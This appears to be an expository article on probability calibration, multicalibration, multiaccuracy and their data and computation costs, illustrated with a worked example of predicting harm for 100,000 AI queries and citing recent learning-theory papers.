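# Multicalibration, outcome indistinguishability and decision calibration for AI predictors

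## What does ordinary calibration promise, and what does it miss?

Calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she announces a 60% chance of rain, on 10% of the days for which she announces 10%, and so on for every probability she uses. Statisticians have studied calibration for about 75 years, and engineers now apply it widely to machine-learning systems. Lane (2025) counted 82 major ways of measuring it in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. But a calibrated forecaster can still be badly wrong about whole classes of cases, so since 2017 theoretical computer scientists have proposed stronger standards, including multicalibration, outcome indistinguishability and decision calibration. The difference matters when a single probability determines an automatic decision,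 such as when an AI system releases an answer only if its estimated chance of causing harm is low.

### The definition, and a predictor that meets it

A predictor is a function f that takes a case x, such as a patient's record or the text of a question, and returns a probability f(x). The outcome y equals 1 if the event in question happens and 0 if it does not. The true probability, written p*(x), is the chance that y = 1 given x under whatever process generates reality. Observers see outcomes and almost never see p*(x). A predictor is calibrated if, for every value v that it returns,

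E[y | f(x) = v] = v,

where E denotes an average. In words, among the cases that receive probability v, a fraction v turn out to be 1. The average runs over all the cases that share the value v, so the condition constrains no single case.

Suppose an operator has a world model, a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, including the consequences of actions. Before releasing each answer, the operator asks the model how likely the release is to lead to harm. For each of 100,000 queries, the model assigns harm a probability of 1%. A tenth of the queries are specialist questions and the rest are routine, and the two kinds differ in risk.

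| Type of query | Queries | Probability assigned | Harms implied | Harms that follow | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | 450 | 0.5% |
| Specialist | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 550 | 5.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

Harm follows in exactly 1% of cases, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But it puts the risk of routine queries at twice the real level and the risk of specialist queries at less than a fifth of the real level. These figures are invented, but the pattern is familiar. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated cancer-risk score of 60% that covers one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

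As Höltgen (2026) puts it in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calibrated predictions show the operator how many events will occur, but not which ones. Calibration also comes with a guarantee for decisions, which Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. A person who must act on a calibrated prediction and nothing else can do no better than treat it as the true probability. For example, if carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught without one is a loss of 0.9, the best rule is to carry it whenever the forecast reaches 10%, just as with a perfect forecast.

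An operator who can also tell specialist queries from routine ones could avert 550 of the 1,000 harms by withholding a tenth of the answers, but couldn't learn this from the predictor's output. The predicted total also becomes unreliable when some harms are worse than others. Höltgen proves that expected utilities add up to the utility a person actually receives if the predictions are calibrated separately on each set of cases with the same stakes. If a specialist harm is ten times as bad as a routine one, the predictions imply a total harm of 900 + 10 × 100 = 1,900 units, while the actual total is 450 + 10 × 550 = 5,950.

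### Calibration without knowledge

The predictor in the example assigns everything the same number, the overall frequency of harm (the base rate). A predictor that does this is calibrated whatever the subject. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain each evening is calibrated, and so is a colleague with a crystal ball who always announces 0% or 100% and is always right. A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowledge when the forecasts vary and the climate is unstable. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that randomized strategies can achieve calibration over a long sequence of predictions with no knowledge of the process that generates the outcomes. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) cites this result as the reason calibration alone cannot identify expertise.

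Models are also often knowledgeable but poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 language models on 200 questions using their stated confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

Two calibrated predictors can give different numbers for the same case. A predictor that assigned 0.5% to routine queries and 5.5% to specialist ones would also be calibrated. The predicted risk for a given specialist query would then be 1% under one predictor and 5.5% under the other. Gopalan and Hu point out that these figures don't contradict each other, because each is an average over a different set of cases.

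### Measuring the error

Real predictors miss the standard by some margin, and the usual measure of the margin is the expected calibration error, or ECE: the average gap between the probability a predictor assigns and the frequency that follows, weighted by how often it assigns each probability. In symbols,

ECE = E | E[y | f(x)] − f(x) |.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) expresses the expected calibration error (ECE) in counts. If a forecaster announces a probability of rain qᵢ on nᵢ out of T days, and it rains on mᵢ of those nᵢ days, the ECE is the sum of |mᵢ − qᵢnᵢ| over all the announced values, divided by T. A forecaster who announces 40% on half the days and 60% on the other half, when it rains on 20% and 80% of those days respectively, has an ECE of 0.2.

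Current language models can do much worse. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then state its chance on each. The stated chances averaged 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103, for an ECE of 0.513. That is almost exactly the difference between the two averages, so nearly all of the error was overconfidence. The sample is a harsh test because it includes only problems for which the model's own estimate was high.

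Predictions seldom repeat exactly, so analysts sort them into bins and compare the average prediction with the average outcome in each. The resulting plot, the reliability diagram, goes back to Murphy and Winkler in 1977, according to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022). Binning can hide the fact that ECE may jump when predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu consider two equally common cases, a with outcome 0 and b with outcome 1. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to both has an ECE of zero. Now lower the prediction for a by a tiny amount ε and raise the one for b by the same amount. The predictor has improved, if anything, but it now returns two distinct values, each nearly 1/2 away from the truth, and the ECE jumps to 1/2 − ε. With bins, the computed ECE is either zero or almost 1/2, depending on whether the number of bins is odd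 or even.

Smooth calibration error removes the jump. ECE can be written as the largest value of E[w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))] over all weighting functions w with values between −1 and 1. The maximum is reached when w is 1 at predictions that are too low on average and −1 at predictions that are too high. The smooth version allows only functions w that change by no more than the prediction does, so nearly equal predictions get nearly equal weights. In the two-case example it stays on the order of ε. It is less clear how much ECE's jump matters in practice. Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared binned ECE with a smoothed variant on trained image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely. For the 100,000 queries, the choice makes no difference because ECE and smooth calibration error are both zero.

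### Proper losses

We can also grade predictions by assigning each one a penalty, called a loss. A loss is proper if the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true probability. Squared loss, (f(x) − y)², is proper. If the true chance is p and the forecaster announces v, the expected loss is (v − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at v = p. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened, is also proper. Unlike ECE, these losses give better scores to forecasters who know more. Dawid's crystal-ball forecaster has a squared loss of zero, while her colleague has a squared loss of 0.25.

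A loss is hard to interpret because it combines several quantities in one figure. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide it into three parts. Calibration loss measures the gap between each score and how often the outcome occurs among cases with that score. Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases that share a score. Irreducible loss comes from the randomness that would remain even for a predictor equal to p*.

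For the 100,000 queries, the average squared loss is 0.0099. Calibration loss contributes nothing. If all queries of one type carry the same risk, grouping loss is 0.9 × (0.005 − 0.01)² + 0.1 × (0.055 − 0.01)² = 0.000225, and the remaining 0.009675 is irreducible. (If risk also varies within a type, the grouping loss is larger.) A predictor that separated the two types perfectly would therefore lower the squared loss by only about 2%. It would lower log loss, which is more sensitive to errors at small probabilities, by about 11%. When harm is rare, a serious error about a dangerous minority barely changes the overall score. An operator who sees only the 0.0099 also cannot tell how much of it is irreducible. Perez-Lebel and colleagues make the same point about a squared-loss score of 0.15, which could belong to an optimal predictor or to a poor one.

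### Why nobody can check the true probability case by case

Requiring f(x) = p*(x) for every x would fix this, but we can't check that requirement from single outcomes. Each outcome is 0 or 1, and neither value confirms or refutes a prediction of 1%. To estimate a frequency, we need several similar cases, and the more we know about a case, the fewer others resemble it. Dawid gives the example of estimating the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months. An insurer can look up people of Sam's age and sex, then the smokers among them, then those who also share his diet and exercise habits. Each added detail changes the estimate and leaves fewer matching people, until only Sam is left.

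Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a theorem about this difficulty. Suppose no case ever recurs, and a statistician wants an interval that contains p*(x) with 90% probability, without making any assumptions about how the data arise. Any such interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, with 90% probability. This is because the records would look the same whether every query had a 1% chance of causing harm or a scattered 1% of queries were certain to cause it. If the true probability were 1% everywhere, then by Barber's formula a 90% interval would have to be at least 0.05 wide on average, five times the probability itself, and a 99% interval at least 0.5 wide, no matter how much data the statistician had.

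Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, showed how much cases must repeat for the intervals to shrink. Let M be the number of distinct cases that make up nearly all of the traffic and n the sample size. If M is far above n², almost every case in the sample appears only once and the intervals cannot shrink. If M is far below n², enough cases appear twice to compare their outcomes, and the width of the intervals can shrink in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). For 100,000 queries, n² is ten billion, and the number of distinct free-text questions of any length easily exceeds that. A statistician can avoid this limit by assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities, but the intervals are then only as reliable as the assumption.

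Whether p*(x) is a fact about the world is also open to question, though the stronger standards do not depend on the answer. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) observes that outcomes cannot show whether nature is random or follows a fixed course that observers lack the information or computing power to predict. Höltgen goes further and argues that every probability depends on a choice of what to leave out of the description of a case. The definition of p*(x) fits this view in part, because p*(x) is the chance given x, and a richer description of the query would change the number.

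### Standards in between

Calibration requires agreement on average over all cases that share a score, while matching p* requires agreement on each case. Forecasters saw early on that intermediate requirements were possible. In Dawid's alternating climate, checking only the odd days reveals the error of a forecaster who always announces 50%, because it rains on all of them. Dawid's strictest criterion requires calibration on every subset of days that one can select using the information the forecaster had. Any two forecasters who satisfy it must agree with each other in the long run, but no method can guarantee satisfying it.

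Research on algorithmic fairness produced a version that a learner can achieve. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017, published in 2018), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues considered a lender that assigns the same low probability of repayment to every member of a disadvantaged community. The probability is right on average, but the lender turns away members who would repay. Accuracy on every conceivable subgroup would amount to knowing p*, which is impossible from a small sample, so they asked for accuracy on the subgroups that a limited computation could identify from the data. This condition, called multicalibration, requires calibration on every group in a chosen collection at once, and the groups may overlap. The idea has since spread through learning theory. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026), for example, uses calibration in proofs about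 which problems are computationally hard, together with multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that requires only that the average prediction match the average outcome on each group.

Dwork and colleagues introduced outcome indistinguishability, which uses tests instead of groups. It requires that no test in a chosen class, given a case and an outcome, can distinguish real outcomes from those generated by the predictor more than slightly better than chance. Decision calibration requires predictions to be unbiased on the events that the user's decisions depend on, so that the user can estimate losses correctly.

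## What does multicalibration require, and how is it achieved?

The predictor that assigns a 1% risk of harm to all 100,000 queries is calibrated overall, but it fails multicalibration if specialist queries, whose real risk is 5.5%, are one of the chosen groups. To achieve multicalibration, an algorithm repeatedly finds a group on which the predictions are wrong and corrects them there.

### The definition

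Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, use a version of the definition that fits in one line. Choose a class C of auditors. An auditor is a function c that takes a case x and its prediction f(x) and returns a weight between −1 and 1. The predictor f is multicalibrated for C, with tolerance γ, if every auditor c in C satisfies

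|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ.

The residual, y − f(x), is the outcome minus the prediction. If the residuals are unrelated to the weights, positive and negative terms cancel and the average is close to zero. An average far from zero means that the predictions tend to be too high, or tend to be too low, on the cases weighted by c.

The simplest auditor gives weight 1 to the members of a group and 0 to everyone else. If the group makes up a share μ of all cases, the average equals μ times the group's bias (its average outcome minus its average prediction). The inequality therefore limits the bias to γ/μ, which is looser for smaller groups. With γ = 0.001, the bias can reach one percentage point in a group with a tenth of the cases, and ten points in a group with a hundredth. When harm is rare, γ has to be very small. The specialist queries make up a tenth of cases and have a bias of 0.045,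 so the average is 0.0045. If the operator checked only this group and the routine one with γ = 0.005, the constant 1% predictor would pass, even though it understates the specialist risk by a factor of more than five.

Calibration on a group requires more than a correct average, so auditors also take f(x) as an input. An auditor can give group members a weight of +1 at predicted values that are too low for the group and −1 at those that are too high, and give everyone else a weight of 0. The average weighted residual then equals μ times the expected calibration error (ECE) within the group. If C contains every such weighting for every group in the collection, the ECE within each group is at most γ/μ. For the whole population, μ is 1, so the ordinary ECE is at most γ.

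### Multiaccuracy and the 2018 definition

If auditors cannot use f(x), the condition becomes multiaccuracy, which requires only that the group averages be right: |E[c(x) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ for every c in the class.

Suppose a predictor correctly assigns routine queries a 0.5% risk but splits specialist queries by an irrelevant feature such as length, assigning 1% to half of them and 10% to the other half. Every specialist query actually carries a 5.5% risk. The average prediction for specialist queries is right, so the predictor is multiaccurate for the two groups. But if the operator withholds answers with a predicted risk of 5% or more, 5,000 specialist answers still go out. The predictions imply 50 harms from those answers, while the actual total is about 275. An auditor that can select "specialist and predicted 1%" finds the error.

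The advantage of multiaccuracy is that ordinary regression achieves it. Suppose f is a weighted sum of the functions c in the class, and we choose the weights to minimize squared loss. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, −2E[c(x)(y − f(x))], is zero, which is what multiaccuracy requires. This probably explains a simulation result in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026). A random forest, which is a flexible model made of many decision trees, was often more accurate overall than a plain linear model but could still have the larger bias on groups defined by two yes-or-no attributes. The linear model's group biases grew when Ye and Li left those attributes out of the fitting.

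The original definition, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, uses level sets instead of auditors. It takes a collection of groups and divides each group S into level sets, one for each value v that the predictor gives to members of S. Apart from a fraction α of S, the average true probability in each level set must be within α of v. This tolerance is relative to the size of the level set, whereas γ is relative to the whole population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose it because of a problem with checking level sets one at a time and weighting their errors by their share of the population. A predictor could then spread its predictions over thousands of slightly different values, making each level set too small for its error to exceed the tolerance. The auditor version prevents this by allowing weightings that add up the errors across values.

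Błasiok and colleagues also note that the original definition corresponds to auditors of the form g(x) · w(f(x)), while theirs allows any function of x and f(x). The general form is more convenient when the auditor is a neural network, which can take f(x) as one more input.

### Standards between the two

The product form also suggests some intermediate standards. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, keep the groups fixed and vary the functions w. If w is always 1, the result is multiaccuracy. If w can pick out any narrow interval of predictions, the result is full multicalibration. In between, degree-k multicalibration allows polynomials in f(x) of degree up to k − 1. Degree 2 therefore adds a single condition for each group:

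E[c(x) · f(x) · (y − f(x))] ≈ 0.

This already prevents a kind of overconfidence, because if the condition holds exactly, the predictions on a group vary no more than the true probabilities do. Within each group, the average of f(x)p*(x) equals the average of f(x)², so the average of (p*(x) − f(x))² equals the average of p*(x)² minus the average of f(x)². That difference can't be negative, since it is the average of a square. The predictor that split the specialist queries into 1% and 10% violates the condition, because its predictions vary while the true risk is constant.

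When events are rare, though, the violation is small. For that predictor, the degree-2 average is only about −0.0002, while the average for the auditor that selects specialist queries with a 1% prediction is 0.00225, more than ten times as large in magnitude. Some errors don't violate the degree-2 conditions at all. Suppose a predictor gives a third of the specialist queries 1%, a third 4% and a third 7%, and the actual rates are 2%, 2% and 8%. The errors are +1, −2 and +1 percentage points, which sum to zero. They also sum to zero when multiplied by the predictions, since 1 × 1 − 4 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 0. The degree-2 conditions therefore hold exactly, even though the queries with a 1% prediction cause harm at twice that rate.

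Another compromise is calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires multiaccuracy on the groups and calibration over the whole population. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) places it in the middle of three tiers, because it is about as hard to achieve as multiaccuracy and offers some of the benefits of full multicalibration. It does not guarantee calibration within each group, since errors at a given score can cancel out between groups.

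### Auditing and patching

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave the first algorithm for multicalibration, and most later ones follow the same pattern. It can start from a constant prediction of 1/2 or from a predictor that someone has already trained. In the notation of Błasiok and colleagues, each round has three steps:

1. Search C for an auditor c for which β = E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))] is larger than γ in absolute value.
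2. If there is one, replace f(x) with f(x) + β · c(x, f(x)), and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
3. If there is none, stop.

When the process stops, f is multicalibrated by definition. What needs proof is that it stops at all, because a patch that fixes one group can disturb another that overlaps it. The proof tracks the squared loss, L(f) = E[(y − f(x))²]. Let g be the patched predictor before the cut-off, so that g = f + βc. Expanding the square gives

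(y − g)² = (y − f)² − 2βc(y − f) + β²c².

The average of c(y − f) is β, so taking averages gives

L(g) = L(f) − 2β² + β²E[c²] ≤ L(f) − β²,

because c² is never more than 1. The cut-off can only help: outcomes are 0 or 1, so moving a prediction back into the range between them brings it closer to every possible outcome. Each patch therefore lowers the squared loss by at least β², which is more than γ². The loss is at most 1 to begin with and can't go below zero, so the process ends in fewer than 1/γ² patches, however many groups there are and however they overlap.

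Since squared loss is the average of (f(x) − p*(x))² plus a constant that doesn't depend on f, each patch also brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities on average. For the same reason, an operator who patches a good existing predictor need not give up accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that if multicalibration changes a predictor's outputs a lot, the change is an improvement in squared error, up to a small term that depends on the tolerance. (Błasiok and colleagues use the lemma in the other direction, to argue that large networks trained to minimal loss seldom need patching.)

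The final predictor is the starting one plus a list of patches, so its size depends on the number of patches and the complexity of a single group's membership rule. It doesn't depend on the number of groups or how complicated p* is. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that a compact multicalibrated predictor exists for any p*, provided that the membership rules are simple and no group is too small. Estimating a separate rate for each combination of attributes would soon exhaust the data, because 30 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations.

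Real data complicate the procedure in two ways. First, an operator has to estimate β from a sample, so late patches may fit noise. Ye and Li found that patching can start to raise the prediction error, and they recommend stopping early based on violations measured on separate validation data. Second, most versions of the algorithm sort the predictions into bins in every round. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, note that the results are sensitive to bin width, since narrow bins contain too few cases.

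Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyze an alternative inspired by *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a method used in hundreds of production models at Meta. In each round, an ordinary learner fits the outcomes using the previous prediction as an extra feature, with no rounding between rounds. They prove that the result depends on which corrections the learner can express. If it can add a multiple of any auditor b(x) to the old prediction, the final predictor is multiaccurate. If it can also restrict the correction to a chosen interval of old predictions, the final predictor is multicalibrated after a single rounding at the end. That rounding is necessary in general because ECE can jump when nearly equal predictions count as separate values.

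### The 100,000 queries, patched

To patch the constant 1% predictor, let C contain two auditors, one for specialist queries and one for routine queries. For the specialist group, β = 0.1 × 0.045 = 0.0045, and for the routine group, β = 0.9 × (−0.005) = −0.0045. These values are equal and opposite because the predictor is right on average across all queries.

The lemma adds β · c, which raises the specialist prediction by only 0.0045, from 1% to 1.45%. This conservative step works for any auditor. For a group, the best step is β divided by the group's share μ, which corrects the whole bias and lowers the loss by β²/μ. The original algorithm takes steps of this kind.

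| Stage | Routine prediction | Specialist prediction | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 0.0099000 |
| After the specialist patch | 1% | 5.5% | 0.0096975 |
| After the routine patch | 0.5% | 5.5% | 0.0096750 |

The first patch makes ordinary calibration worse. The predictions now imply 1,450 harms instead of the actual 1,000, and the ECE rises from zero to 0.0045. The squared loss still falls, which is why the proof relies on the loss and not on a count of the groups that are currently correct. The second patch restores calibration. If all queries of one type carry the same risk, the two patches together remove all of the original predictor's grouping loss. The grouping loss was only about 2% of the squared loss, but an operator who withholds answers above a 2% risk of harm now withholds all the specialist answers instead of none.

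With the lemma's smaller steps and γ = 0.001, the process takes 15 patches on the specialist group and one on the routine group. It stops at 4.6% for specialist queries and 0.55% for routine ones because the remaining error is within the tolerance. The general upper bound, 1/γ², is a million patches.

### Why the search is a learning problem

The lemma limits the number of patches but not the work of finding each one. The obvious method is to check every group in turn, which takes time proportional to the number of groups. That number can be large even when simple rules define the groups. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by fixing the values of four.

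A faster search would amount to weak agnostic learning, a known task in learning theory. The learner receives cases with labels between −1 and 1. If some rule in a given class has at least a certain correlation with the labels, the learner must return a function that is also correlated with them, though perhaps less strongly. The task is "agnostic" because no rule in the class has to explain the labels well, and "weak" because the returned function needs only a slight correlation.

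We can turn an audit into this task by choosing a prediction level v and labeling each case with its residual if its prediction is close to v, and with zero otherwise. If the predictions near v are too low on some group, the group's membership rule is correlated with these labels, and the average product of rule and label is the β of the audit. If the predictions are too high, the same holds with the signs reversed. The function that the learner returns works as a patch even if it doesn't describe any group in the collection, because the lemma holds for any function with values between −1 and 1.

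Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved the converse, that a fast way to build multicalibrated predictors gives a fast way to do weak agnostic learning. Suppose some rule in the class guesses a set of 0-or-1 labels somewhat better than a coin toss. If a predictor is calibrated on the group defined by that rule, its predictions must move away from 1/2, so guessing 1 whenever f(x) is above 1/2 also beats the coin toss. Casacuberta and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that such guesses do at least as well as the best rule in the class, and that multiaccuracy plus overall calibration is enough to guarantee this. They also showed that multiaccuracy alone is not enough, by constructing a case in which a rule has a correlation of 1/2 with the labels but nothing computed from the multiaccurate predictor's outputs has any correlation with them.

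This makes multicalibration hard to achieve for rich classes, because agnostic learning is computationally hard. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time grows at least as a fixed power of the number of groups. Practitioners therefore use heuristics, such as fitting a small decision tree or a regression to the residuals. If the fit finds no violations, either the predictor has none in the class or the learner was too weak to find them, and the operator can't tell which. The operator can therefore guarantee only the absence of violations that the learner could have detected.

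### Who chooses the groups?

The class can't include every group because, as the philosopher Hu (2024) points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, we can define a group that contains only the cases an imperfect predictor gets wrong. In the example, the 1,000 queries that led to harm are such a group, and the 1% prediction is off by 99 percentage points on it. A rule could define this group by listing the exact texts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that such a group might reflect a pattern the learner neglected or might just be bad luck. They restrict the class to groups that a limited computation could identify, which excludes a list of 1,000 unrelated texts but allows "specialist question".

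Multicalibration is relative to a class of groups, so two people who choose different classes can disagree about whether the same predictor is multicalibrated. Hu illustrates this with a risk score that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. People with a score of 8 have an 80% chance of the outcome within each race and each age group, but the chance is 92.5% for men with that score and 67.5% for women. For Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, the figure is 80% by race or age, 67.5% by sex, and 70% when all three attributes are combined. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. Hu argues that adding more groups improves accuracy but never determines which group gives the right number for Emily, so calibration on groups can't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone who receives it.

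Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, accept that data can't determine individual probabilities, but show that data can resolve most disagreements about them. When two predictors differ substantially on many cases, the method selects either the cases where the first gives the higher number or those where the second does, whichever group shows the larger disagreement. The two average predictions differ on that group, so at least one must differ from the observed average. The method corrects the predictor that is wrong and compares the two again. Each correction lowers the squared loss, so the process soon ends with two predictors that agree on almost every case. For example, the constant 1% predictor and one that gives specialist queries 5.5% disagree on those 10,000 queries, and the 550 harms among them show that the first is wrong. This doesn't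 answer Hu's objection, since two predictors can agree and both be wrong, but it does give an operator a way to discover groups that nobody thought to list.

In practice, people usually list the groups explicitly. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes fixed lists of interpretable groups as common in experiments. For a dataset of 447,998 online comments, it uses 13 groups based on which identities a comment mentions, such as religion or gender. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) notes that users typically specify as many groups as they can think of. It proposes reporting the worst result after weighting each group by its signal-to-noise ratio, so that a tiny group with a noisy average doesn't dominate.

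A list of groups can omit one that matters, so several proposals do without a list. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) looks for groups in the predictor's internal representation of the cases. Tax and colleagues' method needs no list of protected groups, although the form of the learner still determines which patterns it can correct. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) checks every subgroup in the dataset, which removes the need to choose groups, but it makes no prediction where it can't satisfy the check.

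None of these methods can find a group that can't be identified from the inputs. If a query's record contains its text but not its sender, no auditor can distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner who types the same words. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an extreme case in which their lender's only data on people is whether they belong to the disadvantaged community. A predictor that gives every member the community's average repayment rate is then multicalibrated for every class of groups that the data can define.

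## How much data and computation does multicalibration need?

The number of labeled examples needed depends mainly on how much error the operator will accept. With the best known algorithms, halving the accepted error multiplies the number of examples by about eight, while doubling the number of groups adds little. The groups affect computation more, because an algorithm has to search them for errors.

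### The cost of audit-and-patch

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues sorts predictions into levels of width λ. Within each group, it looks for levels where the average prediction is off by more than about α, skipping any level that holds less than a share αλ of the group. If the smallest group makes up a share μ of all cases, the smallest set the algorithm must check makes up a share β = αλμ. Estimating an average to within α takes about 1/α² examples, and only a fraction β of the sample falls in the smallest set, so the whole sample needs about 1/(α²β) examples. For α = λ = 0.1, that is 10,000/μ, ignoring constants and the number of groups.

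The real cost is higher because every patch changes the predictions, and with them the sets to check next. If the algorithm keeps returning to the same examples, late patches may fit noise. Drawing fresh examples for each patch avoids this but brings the total to about 1/(α⁴β²), or 100 million. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse the examples under differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to each answer so that no single record can influence it much. The algorithm submits its average prediction for a set and receives either a confirmation that the prediction is close enough or a noisy estimate of the actual rate. The answers reveal little about individual records, so the corrections also hold for cases outside the sample. Apart from constants and smaller logarithmic terms, the bound becomes

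log|C| / (α⁴ · λ^1.5 · μ^1.5),

where |C| is the number of groups. Again ignoring the group class, this comes to about 316,000 examples at α = λ = 0.1. At α = 0.01 it comes to about 3 billion if the levels stay 0.1 wide, and to 100 billion if they also narrow to 0.01. If the smallest group has a tenth of the cases, each figure grows by a factor of about 32.

### The best possible rate

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina and colleagues, 2026) determines how many examples multicalibration needs. The paper multiplies each group's share of all cases by the ECE within that group, and takes the largest product as the error. This is the quantity that the tolerance γ limits in the auditor definition. To keep this error to at most γ, the original algorithm needs about 1/γ⁷ examples. The paper proves that about 1/γ³ are enough and that no algorithm can do better in general, apart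 from logarithmic factors. Plain calibration needs only about 1/γ², because a learner can estimate the base rate and assign it to every case.

The extra factor of 1/γ comes from having to get about 1/γ separate levels right. The proof of the lower bound uses about m = 1/γ equally common cases, whose true probabilities rise in uneven steps. The unevenness encodes a hidden string of bits, each of which shifts a probability by about 1/m. A small collection of groups forces any multicalibrated predictor to match these probabilities closely, so the learner has to recover the string. Telling apart two probabilities that differ by 1/m takes about m² examples of that case, so the m cases together take about m³ examples, or 1/γ³.

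This argument works only if the number of groups grows as γ shrinks, though slow growth is enough. If the number is fixed, the learner can sort cases by the groups they belong to and estimate a rate for each combination. For two groups, specialist and routine queries, this takes about 1/γ² examples, the same as plain calibration. But k groups can produce 2^k combinations, or 8,192 for 13 groups, in which case sorting helps only if γ is below about 1/8,192.

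The algorithm of Collina and colleagues produces a randomized predictor, which draws its prediction from a distribution each time it is used. Noarov and Roth (2026) point out in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that two identical people could then receive different predictions, and that the randomness complicates audits. Drawing once for each case and keeping the result doesn't always preserve calibration. Suppose two cases are equally common, one always with outcome 0 and the other always with outcome 1. For the first case, a randomized predictor predicts 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it predicts 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise. Among predictions of 1/3, a third of the outcomes are 1, and among predictions of 2/3, two thirds are, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But however we fix the draws, the ECE is at least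 1/6.

The problem arises only for cases common enough to matter individually. Noarov and Roth use part of the data to build a confidence interval for the outcome rate of each repeated case, and they allow only predictions near that interval. Frequent cases get narrow intervals, so it hardly matters which draw the algorithm keeps. Rare cases get wide intervals, but their errors average out. The resulting deterministic predictor needs about

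(1/γ + log|C|) / γ²

examples, while the best earlier method needed about 1/γ⁶. The formula also shows how little the number of groups matters. At γ = 0.01, 1/γ is 100, while the logarithm of 63 million, the number of groups that four out of 100 yes-or-no attributes can define, is only 18.

For an infinite class of groups, a measure of the class's richness replaces the logarithm. The usual measure for yes-or-no rules is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of cases that the rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found that a related measure, the fat-shattering dimension, governs how many examples are needed when the tests use the case and the outcome but not the prediction. A narrower class of tests can therefore need fewer examples. For instance,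 a developer may have too little data to make a self-driving car's obstacle detector accurate on everything, but enough to rule out errors about pedestrians while tolerating errors about leaves.

### Weaker and stricter versions

Calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires calibration overall but only correct averages on the groups, needs less data than multicalibration. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove a rate of about 1/γ^2.5 for randomized predictors and 1/γ^(8/3) for deterministic ones, although their deterministic method can take exponential time. The randomized algorithm needs less data because of how it rounds scores to a grid of m levels. It rounds each score up or down at random, in proportions that preserve the average, and spaces the levels to suit the distribution of scores. The errors at neighboring levels then nearly cancel, leaving an error of about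 1/m², whereas the error from rounding each score to the nearest level can be about 1/m. A coarser grid is therefore enough.

Swap multicalibration is stricter than ordinary multicalibration. The ordinary error adds up one group's biases across all predicted values, while the swap error uses the worst group at each value. If a predictor is wrong about specialist queries when it predicts 1% and about non-English queries when it predicts 4%, only the swap error counts both mistakes in full. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, shows that a low swap error requires about d/γ³ examples even with unlimited computation. A low ordinary error requires only about 1/γ³ + d/γ².

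The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Every row except the last assumes that the number of groups is at most a fixed power of 1/γ. The rates are for the worst case, so a particular problem may need far fewer examples.

| Standard and error measure | Predictor | Examples needed | At γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall (ECE) | Deterministic | 1/γ² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy (larger of overall ECE and worst group average) | Randomized | 1/γ^2.5 | 100,000 |
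| Calibrated multiaccuracy (same measure) | Deterministic | 1/γ^(8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration (ordinary error) | Either | 1/γ³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration (swap error) | Randomized | d/γ³ | d million |

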